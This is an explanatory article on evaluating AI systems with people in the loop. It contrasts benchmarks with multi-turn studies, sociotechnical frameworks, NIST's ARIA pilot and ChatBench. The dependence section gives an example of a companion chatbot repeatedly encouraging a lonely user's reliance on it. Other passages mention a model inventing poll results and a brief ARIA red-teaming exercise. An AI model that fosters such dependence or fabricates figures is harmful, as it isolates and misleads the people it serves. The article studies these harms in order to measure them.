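# Human-AI interaction evaluation and the limits of benchmarks

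## What benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Human-AI interaction evaluation is the study of how well people and AI systems perform together and how using these systems affects people. It is usually contrasted with benchmarks, which test an AI model on its own, without a human user, on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce written replies to written messages.

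The effects of an AI model depend on people and organisations as well as on the model itself. People leave details out of their questions, follow some answers and ignore others. Their habits and skills change over months of use, and companies use their reactions to train models further. Researchers who call their approach sociotechnical therefore study people, organisations and technology as one system. Benchmarks are still the standard way to measure progress in AI, so this section begins with how one works.

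### From a question to a score

A multiple-choice benchmark might ask which mineral the body needs to make haemoglobin: (A) calcium, (B) iron, (C) iodine or (D) zinc. A test program combines the question, the options and an instruction to answer with one letter into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model might reply, "The answer is B." A short script searches the reply for a letter, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The program repeats this for every question, and the average is the score. A model that matches the key on 870 of 1,000 questions scores 87%.

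Once someone has written a benchmark's items, running it costs little and needs no volunteers. Anyone can repeat it on next year's model, and the scores are comparable because every model is scored on the same items by the same rule. Benchmarks suit jobs that a model does without a person and whose result a program can check, such as turning a plain-language request into a database query. They also work for detecting outputs that are bad in themselves. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, criticise relying on such tests but accept that they identify toxic or illegal content effectively.

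### Whether the score means what its label suggests

A model's score on haemoglobin questions matters mainly as evidence of something broader, such as medical knowledge or reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

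*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LLM benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 benchmark papers, published up to 2024 at six leading conferences, and separated what each benchmark was meant to measure from the task and scoring rule used to measure it. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right number. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Solving a word problem also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and some of the rise in scores over the years probably comes from test problems that leaked into models'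 training text.

The tests in the 445 papers were often only loosely connected to what they were meant to measure. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested notions such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, small differences in scores are hard to interpret. On a 100-question test, a model with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%, depending on which questions come up, so a two-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better. The review also has limitations, since it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately well.

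Benchmarks can also lack ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. Someone short of iron might tell a chatbot that they are tired all the time and leave out the change of diet that would explain it. A model can score 87% on multiple-choice questions about minerals and still handle that conversation badly. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while 18.5% relied on multiple choice alone.

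### Single turns, one user, no effects

A multiple-choice benchmark is a static evaluation, meaning it scores single responses to fixed inputs. An interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns (each a message and its reply), measures the exchange's effect on the user, or does both. Ibrahim and colleagues count an automated test with a realistic simulated user as interactive and a human study of isolated replies as static, so the category does not depend on whether a human takes part.

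They argue that static tests miss harms that build up through repeated use, because evaluators currently test one turn at a time, assume a single "universal" user, and score outputs instead of effects on people.

Testing one turn at a time misses harm that is *compositional*, meaning that individually harmless replies form a harmful pattern. Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot every evening about a quarrel with a friend, and each time it assures him that it will always be there for him. Each reply would pass a safety test, but thirty in a row may teach him to stop calling the friend. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated encouragement of dependence as its example of a pattern that scores for isolated replies cannot capture. Other harm is *emergent*, meaning that the behaviour appears only after several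 turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship appear disproportionately later in a conversation and seldom in the opening reply, so a test that stops after one reply will usually miss them.

Most test prompts come from researchers or paid crowdworkers, which is how benchmarks end up with a "universal" user. Real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond differently to them, but an average over one style of prompt hides those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that they refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seemed to be asking.

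The choice to score outputs is the most fundamental of the three problems because better prompts cannot fix it. A classifier can flag manipulative language in a reply, but finding out whether that language changed anyone's decision requires studying the people who read it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have linked a particular model behaviour to a particular effect, a cheaper static test for that behaviour can serve as a proxy.

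In a randomized experiment, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, such as one that studies with an AI tutor and a control group that studies without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference in marks that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the tutor caused it. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate a standardized effect size by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual marks spread. If the tutored group averages 74 and the control group 70, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4, and the average tutored student does better than about two thirds of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

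When researchers haven't run an experiment, they often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities move together. A correlation between hours spent with a chatbot and loneliness would not show whether the chatbot makes people lonely or lonely people seek it out.

### The same task over several turns

The gap left by testing one turn at a time is the easiest to measure, because the same task can be given in one message or several. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task from programming to summarising documents, and split each into pieces. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will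 be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and explains in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

A user simulator, a language model playing the human user, revealed at most one piece of the task per turn and reworded it to fit the conversation. Nobody told the model under test that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that the model got credit for its best attempt. This scoring rule favours the conversational format, because a model that receives the whole task at once gets only one try.

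The 15 models still did 39% worse on average, measured relative to their original scores rather than in percentage points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on the maths problems, a drop of 21 percentage points, or 23% of its original score. On summaries it fell only 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, but that was half of its original score.

To test whether splitting the tasks into pieces had garbled them, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so spreading the pieces across messages had caused the decline, mostly by making results erratic. Across ten runs of each task, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. In the transcripts, models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then build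 on their own wrong answer even after the user had supplied the facts that contradicted it. Repeating all earlier details in every new message recovered only about 15 to 20% of the loss.

Laban and colleagues concede that a simulated user who reveals one fact at a time is artificial, but they found the same problem in a follow-up with two models when they split the task into just two pieces. They also think the simulation overstates how well the models would do with real users, who may never supply the missing fact.

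The models in that study are now old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, discussed this concern but considered the conclusions still relevant, and gave the study one of the conference's two top awards. Later tests mostly support its conclusions, though the drops are smaller. When Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, against 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored best on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that require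 several linked facts and found a relative drop of 17%, or 11.7% when the models could also use a document search. The search method that did best with complete questions lost the most points in conversation. Single-turn rankings are therefore a poor guide to which system handles a real conversation best.

How much of the drop remains depends on what the user does. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of GSM8K problems given in one message and 96.0% when the user held back a couple of details, so the drop has nearly disappeared on easy maths. But accuracy fell to 80.5% when the user also corrected earlier details and switched over from a related task. On a harder test of web research, the same model's accuracy fell from 65% to 46% when the user only held back details.

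In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of medical dialogues with questions from real patients, GPT-5's mean score also fell, from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. But follow-up questions may simply be harder than opening ones, a problem the split-instruction tests avoid by holding the task constant.

Two experiments offer evidence about the cause. Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve issuing commands to other software, but fell by 13.3 points on programming, where the earlier drafts evidently helped. The average gain was 2.7 points, so a model's earlier replies hurt its performance only on some tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models to wait or ask when details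 were missing, and then to match, at the end of a conversation, the answers they would have given to the complete question. On maths problems the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability but had failed to use it in conversation.

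## Trustworthy AI as a property of people and technology together

The idea of treating people and technology as one system comes from studies of British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research, described how new machinery had changed the miners' work. Miners had traditionally worked in small, self-managing groups that did the whole job, from cutting the coal to propping up the roof. The new "longwall" method used machines on a much longer stretch of coal, and managers divided the work among about forty men on three shifts, each with one narrow task. When one shift fell behind, the next could not do its work properly. Output was disappointing, and strain and absence grew. Tavistock researchers later found self-managing teams that used similar equipment but shared the tasks. These teams dug more coal and missed fewer shifts,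 so the machinery alone could not explain the difference.

Sociotechnical theory grew out of these studies. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2008 review that reduces the theory to two principles. The first is that a system's performance depends on how its social and technical parts interact. The second is that improving one part alone, usually the technical one, tends to have unplanned effects that harm the system's overall performance.

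### Five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a similar case about research on fair machine learning, though they draw mainly on science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Programmers rely on abstraction: they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a court or a hiring process, so nobody can find it by inspecting the software alone. They describe five mistakes that result from trying to, which they call "abstraction traps".

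Selbst and colleagues' main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing. A judge sees the estimate and then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The makers might guarantee that the software treats racial groups alike, but judges follow its recommendations only some of the time. Suppose it flags 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants as high risk, and a judge detains 28 of the flagged Black defendants, 20 of the flagged white defendants and no one else. The software meets the guarantee, but the court detains 28% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. An evaluation of the software alone leaves out the judge, who helps decide the outcome. Selbst and colleagues call this kind of omission the *framing trap*.

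Programmers also value reusable code, and the same type of algorithm can predict reoffending, loan defaults or poor performance at work. The *portability trap* is to assume that what worked in one setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Risk-assessment software can similarly fail when it moves from one court to another, because local concerns about fairness differ.

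A third mistake, the *formalism trap*, is to think that a formula can capture a disputed social concept. ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, failed one measure of fairness because its error rates differed across groups. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate across groups. Mathematics cannot settle which definition a court should use. Some parts of fairness also don't show up in outcomes, such as the reason for a decision. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal.

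New tools can also change the people who work with them, and evaluators who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion into the court. Scores may even change a court's aims. In sentencing, they estimate how dangerous a person is, which matters for only some of the recognised aims of punishment. Judges may gradually give less weight to rehabilitation and retribution because no score measures them.

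The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a hearing is often a sign of poverty. If defendants stay away because they can't afford the journey, a bus ticket may help more than a better prediction of who will miss court. A team that starts from the software won't compare the two.

The framing trap applies most directly to benchmarks. A medical benchmark can show that a model answers medical questions correctly, but its score is not enough to show that patients will make better decisions, because the benchmark does not test how patients use those answers.

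### When trust is warranted

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A patient can trust a bad chatbot or distrust a good one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both terms relative to a "contract", something specific that the user expects the AI to do. A person trusts the AI if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The AI is trustworthy if it is able to keep the contract. The same model may therefore be trustworthy for correcting grammar and untrustworthy for calculating doses.

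Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the AI's trustworthiness causes it. One test is whether the trust would fall if someone made the AI worse. For example, two patients might both trust a chatbot's advice on combining medicines. Ana regularly compares its answers with the leaflets in the packets, while Ben just likes its confident tone. If an update made the advice worse but kept the tone, only Ana would notice, so only her trust is warranted, even though the chatbot is currently right for both of them.

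A survey that finds high trust in an AI system is not evidence that the system is trustworthy. It also does not show whether people will rely on the system, that is, act on its answers.

### Official frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the sociotechnical view into its main guidance on AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and traces their risks partly to who operates a system and in what social context. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

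- it works correctly and consistently
- it does not endanger people
- it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- someone answers for its results, and information about it is open
- people can understand how it works and what its output means
- it protects personal data
- it is fair, and its makers keep harmful bias in check

Benchmark accuracy bears mainly on the first. NIST's voluntary framework gives organisations a process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026.

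The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They apply the word "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. Their seven requirements include human agency and oversight, transparency, and accountability. The guidelines are not binding, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them in its preamble and turns some of the same ideas into law.

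Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

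These rules make a system's compliance depend partly on its users. However, Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch, so a company could train its staff and install a stop button but still need a test that includes the overseer to find out whether oversight works.

### Following one risk through three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing safety evaluations into three layers. The *capability* layer covers what the model and its technical components produce. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the *systemic impact* layer covers the system's effects on institutions, the economy and society.

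A chatbot might spread false medical information, such as the claim that a herbal supplement can replace blood pressure tablets. To assess this risk at the capability layer, evaluators ask the model many health questions and count the false answers. At the human interaction layer, they find out whether people who read those answers believe them and would stop taking their tablets.

The second layer can reverse the result of the first. For example, model A might give false answers to 2% of questions but phrase them so persuasively that 80% of readers believe them, while model B gives false answers to 4% but expresses enough doubt that only 20% of readers believe them. If 1,000 people each ask one question, A leaves 16 of them with a false belief (0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000) and B leaves 8 (0.04 × 0.2 × 1,000), even though B's error rate is twice as high.

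At the systemic layer, researchers would study whether untreated high blood pressure becomes more common across whole populations, or people lose trust in health advice generally, when millions use the chatbot. These effects are the hardest to measure because many other things change at the same time. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing safety tests and found that most covered only the capability layer.

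### Choosing a metric for the user's goal

A product for blind children illustrates the gap between the first two layers on a small scale. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, smart glasses that speak the name of each person nearby so that it seems to come from where that person is. The glasses combine a model that locates people in an image with a face recogniser that had scored above 90% in earlier tests. On realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised only 10% of them.

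Microsoft's team worked with ten metrics rather than taking the obvious approach of raising the share of people the system identified correctly in each video frame. They found two of the metrics most valuable. One was the time between a person appearing on camera and the wearer hearing their name, because the aim was to let a child say hello first. The other was the number of times the system made a false identification in three or more frames in a row, because repeated mistakes spoiled the experience while a mistake in a single frame corrected itself.

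Some errors also mattered less than a frame-by-frame score would imply. If the camera was pointing at someone's chest, the glasses signalled where the person's face was and the child could look up. Wearers could not correct the error when the glasses named someone who had already left, and they found this very confusing. The team therefore prioritised false identifications over missed ones. Microsoft's account describes how the team chose its measures but gives no figures on whether children started more conversations.

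### ARIA, a test with people in it

NIST has tried to apply the sociotechnical view on a larger scale through Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme it launched on 28 May 2024 "to advance sociotechnical testing". According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. All were language-model chatbots, and each took on one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals or planning a trip.

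The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. As NIST (2025) explains in the instructions to testers, a spoiler represents information that a system should protect, such as private data or dangerous instructions. The meal planner represents the risks of personalisation, and the trip planner represents the risk that a model will confidently state something false.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, an engineer sent each one a fixed script of prompts. The meal planner had to explain how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, and later for someone with coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to suggest a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In *field testing*, people planned a meal of their own, for as many turns as they liked,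 and then filled in a questionnaire. Model testing belongs to Weidinger's capability layer, red teaming and field testing belong to the human interaction layer, and none of the three measures systemic impact.

Experts then rated the conversations, and NIST converted their ratings and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The scoring system, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), combines these scores in a tree. For the meal planner's scripted test, the experts' ratings were 9.00 for basic functioning, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for broken rules, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for a further question about usefulness, which average 6.30. In the field test, the experts' ratings averaged 3.56 and the median of the testers' ratings was 2.03, and the mean of these two figures is 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores,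 so a low score at one level can't offset a high score at another.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked much riskier in the scripted test than in the field test, while the other two applications looked safer. Part of this comes from the scoring, since the field test includes ratings that the scripted test lacks. On the five expert ratings that both tests share, the meal planner's score still drops from 6.30 in the scripted test to 2.84 in the field test, but the TV application's score rises only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the TV application's poor field result therefore came from the additional ratings, including those from the testers, who found it unhelpful and incomplete.

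Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result. The testers may have missed faults that the experts noticed, which would mean the field test was too lenient. The model may perform badly on scripted prompts. Or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals, which would mean the scripted test was too harsh. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations.

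The scores for these three applications also rest on little data: 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and expert ratings of 196 sessions. The meal planner's worst ratings come from especially small samples. Even experts find conversations difficult to judge. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, NIST recorded "unable to determine" 111 times. CoRIx does not yet include margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications, which also performed different tasks.

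The pilot is most useful for the detail beneath the overall score. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. With the tree, a developer can trace a score of 4.29 back to dissatisfied users or to stale information, which require different fixes. NIST does not intend ARIA for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*.

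On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST has also continued to invest in more conventional testing. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that a separate programme, which began in August 2026, runs models on hidden datasets. Hiding the data prevents models from training on the test questions, but it doesn't show what users do with the answers.

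### Is the idea too broad to test?

If a system includes its users, their employers and the law, it is hard to say where an evaluation should stop, and a theory that can attribute any failure to "the context" is hard to refute. Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA in its first year, concedes part of this point in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, writing that it is often unclear to practitioners how to apply a sociotechnical view to their evaluations.

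Schwartz proposes starting with observation. Evaluators worried about overreliance, for example, could run several rounds of field tests to see how it occurs in realistic situations before defining it precisely and measuring it on a larger scale. Selbst and colleagues also accept that nobody can model everything, and that trying to would remove the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one social element along with the technical one, such as the judge along with the risk score, and stating clearly which elements the evaluation covers. A claim about how a particular tool performs when a particular group of judges uses it can be tested and shown to be false.

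Another complaint is that evaluating people and technology together can blame the model for problems it didn't cause. If a hospital gives its nurses ten seconds to check each suggestion from an AI system, and they miss its errors, it seems unfair to mark down the model for the hospital's staffing. Separating the layers helps, because evaluators can then report the model's error rate and the nurses' detection rate as two results. If nurses at a second hospital use the same model, have a minute for each check and catch most of the errors, working conditions probably explain why the first hospital's nurses missed them, and a better model may not be the cheapest remedy.

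This reply works only if someone compares the same model in different settings or different models in the same setting. The ARIA pilot made neither comparison, since each of the three published results pairs a different model with a different task. The objection is hardest to answer at the systemic layer, where researchers can rarely hold anything constant.

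## Why people using a model score differently from the model alone

Researchers can measure how users change a model's results by giving the same questions to the model alone, to people alone, and to people using the model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 57-subject multiple-choice benchmark that AI companies have often cited when releasing a model.

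### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

Chang and colleagues used 396 questions: 228 in maths, from elementary school to college, 84 in physics and 84 about the morality of someone's behaviour. They left out questions that they or earlier reviewers had found faulty. One question asks which of four numbers, 458, 463, 547 or 559, could not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. (It is 559.)

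For the main study, Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with help from an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's best models, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. People could phrase their messages however they liked, but they had to send at least one per question and could not copy and paste the question. The researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in their head and so has no text to paste.

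About half of the participants, chosen at random, tried each of the nine questions alone before they opened the chat. This *answer-first* condition shows how the same person's answer changes with help. The others had the chatbot from the start (*direct-to-AI*), which is probably closer to everyday use. Everyone received $5, plus 10 cents per correct answer as an incentive. In pilot studies, the bonus raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

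Chang and colleagues also tested both models alone, 50 times per question, in two ways. The *letter-only* method, common on public leaderboards, makes the model reply with a single letter. The *free-text* method gives the model the question and the options with no further instructions and allows a reply of any length. GPT-4o then picks out the final answer.

### A poor forecast of what people achieve

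The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the direct-to-AI condition in the last column. The figures for people alone differ between the two models because different people worked with each.

| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
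| GPT-4o, college maths | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| Llama, high school maths | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores differed by 10. The letter-only gap is probably larger because a model that must reply with one letter can't write out its working. GPT-4o got 49% of the high school maths questions right when it could reply only with a letter and 85% when it could write freely.

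The remaining 10 points can't be subtracted from every benchmark score, because the difference between people using a model and the model alone varies by model and subject. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in maths and physics, by up to 21 points. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in maths and beat it by 23 points on the moral questions. They hardly needed Llama for the moral questions, since people without any help did at least as well.

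The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points in the free-text test, but only 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Chang and colleagues point out that this could affect which model a company deploys. A small model that runs on a phone may be a sensible choice if users lose 5 points of accuracy, but a bad one if they lose 25.

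Free-text scores also predicted poorly which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Some of the mismatch is noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with each model, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. A formula that also included people's accuracy without the model reached a correlation of at most 0.63.

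### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks almost exactly the original question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

To see how people made mistakes despite a model's help, the researchers picked out questions that the model had answered correctly in all 50 of its free-text attempts but that a person using it got wrong. For GPT-4o there were more than 300 such conversations. It gave the correct answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%, so most of the mistakes did not come from users ignoring a correct answer.

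The change usually began with the user's wording. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message did not closely paraphrase the question. People often asked a related but different question, or left out a fact needed for the calculation. With the rounding problem, someone might type "which numbers round to 500?" The chatbot could correctly reply that whole numbers from 450 to 549 do, but the user would still have to compare that range with the four options.

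Conversation could also help people answer questions that the model got wrong alone. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o got right in fewer than 10% of its own attempts but that people using it answered correctly. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of those conversations, which suggests that the way users asked led it to the answer. Some users also chose the right option after the model had recommended a wrong one. This happened more often with Llama, which made more mistakes for users to catch. As a result, the gap between Llama and GPT-4o was smaller when people used them than the models' own scores would suggest. Overall, the chatbots did more good than harm. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the chat and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

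The ban on pasting probably widened the gap. A student with a worksheet can paste in the whole problem and should get results close to the free-text score, so the findings apply best to questions that people have to put into their own words. The participants were also answering someone else's questions for a few cents each. The explanation of their mistakes depends on labels from a model. Chang and colleagues published the conversations, so other researchers can reanalyse them or use them to train simulated users.

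### The forerunner, HALIE

ChatBench built on a smaller study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a framework called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation) and tried it on five kinds of task. In one, 342 online workers took quizzes drawn from 30 MMLU questions, half with a model's help and half without. All four models were early ones, and three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

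On the nutrition questions, TextBabbage did worst alone but tied for best when people used it as an assistant. Such reversals are weak evidence because each subject had only six questions. Lee and colleagues also tested the models alone by making them answer with a letter, a method that ChatBench later showed predicted poorly how people score when using a model.

HALIE gives more detail on how people adjusted. As the quiz went on, they phrased fewer messages as questions and included the answer options more often. One person using Davinci, a model trained only to continue text, found that "cancer is caused by..." worked better than "what causes cancer?" A benchmark that sends every model the same prompt can't measure this kind of learning.

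The research centre that ran the study later published examples of how much the wording mattered (Stanford CRFM, 2023). In one, a standard prompt got the right answer, but a user who introduced the word "impeached" got a wrong one supported by made-up poll results. Invented figures like these were harder to spot than an absurd answer. Some users checked answers themselves by asking several times and trusting an answer more if it stayed the same.

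### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of ChatBench with current models. The closest substitute is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which people with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on difficult biology problems. Some could use models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet.

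The novices with models got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those without. Yet the models often did better alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, the models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on less structured questions. However, a few participants found questions from that test online, which may have raised the score. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, so the individual figures are rough.

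Models may help less with practical work than with written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, in which novices who used models more did not perform better, but access to a model reduced the time and attempts participants needed for cell culture. To explain the limited benefit, the paper suggests that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people and that more skilled users might have benefited more from them.

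GPT-5.5 lost little on easy maths when Tack and colleagues' simulated user held back details, so part of the gap in ChatBench has probably closed since 2024. But a stronger model still can't use a fact the user never mentions, and in medicine that fact can matter more than everything else in the message.

### Medical tests that start too late

Unlike ChatBench participants, who had a complete question on the screen, patients have to work out which facts to include in their question. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term *preformulation gap* for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a problem that a clinician can work with. They argue that most medical tests start after this gap has been closed, with a case description that already contains the relevant symptoms and history. Doctors close the gap by interviewing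 the patient, and much of the diagnosis comes from that interview. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

To illustrate the problem, Hua and colleagues wrote four short scripts in which a patient's first message sounds vague or harmless. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentions thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, stomach pain and strange breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

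Each of the four scripts was run once on each of three models. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models did this when given a short instruction to ask first. Early advice isn't always wrong, but a patient who reads about toast and small sips of water may close the chat before reaching the questions at the end of the reply.

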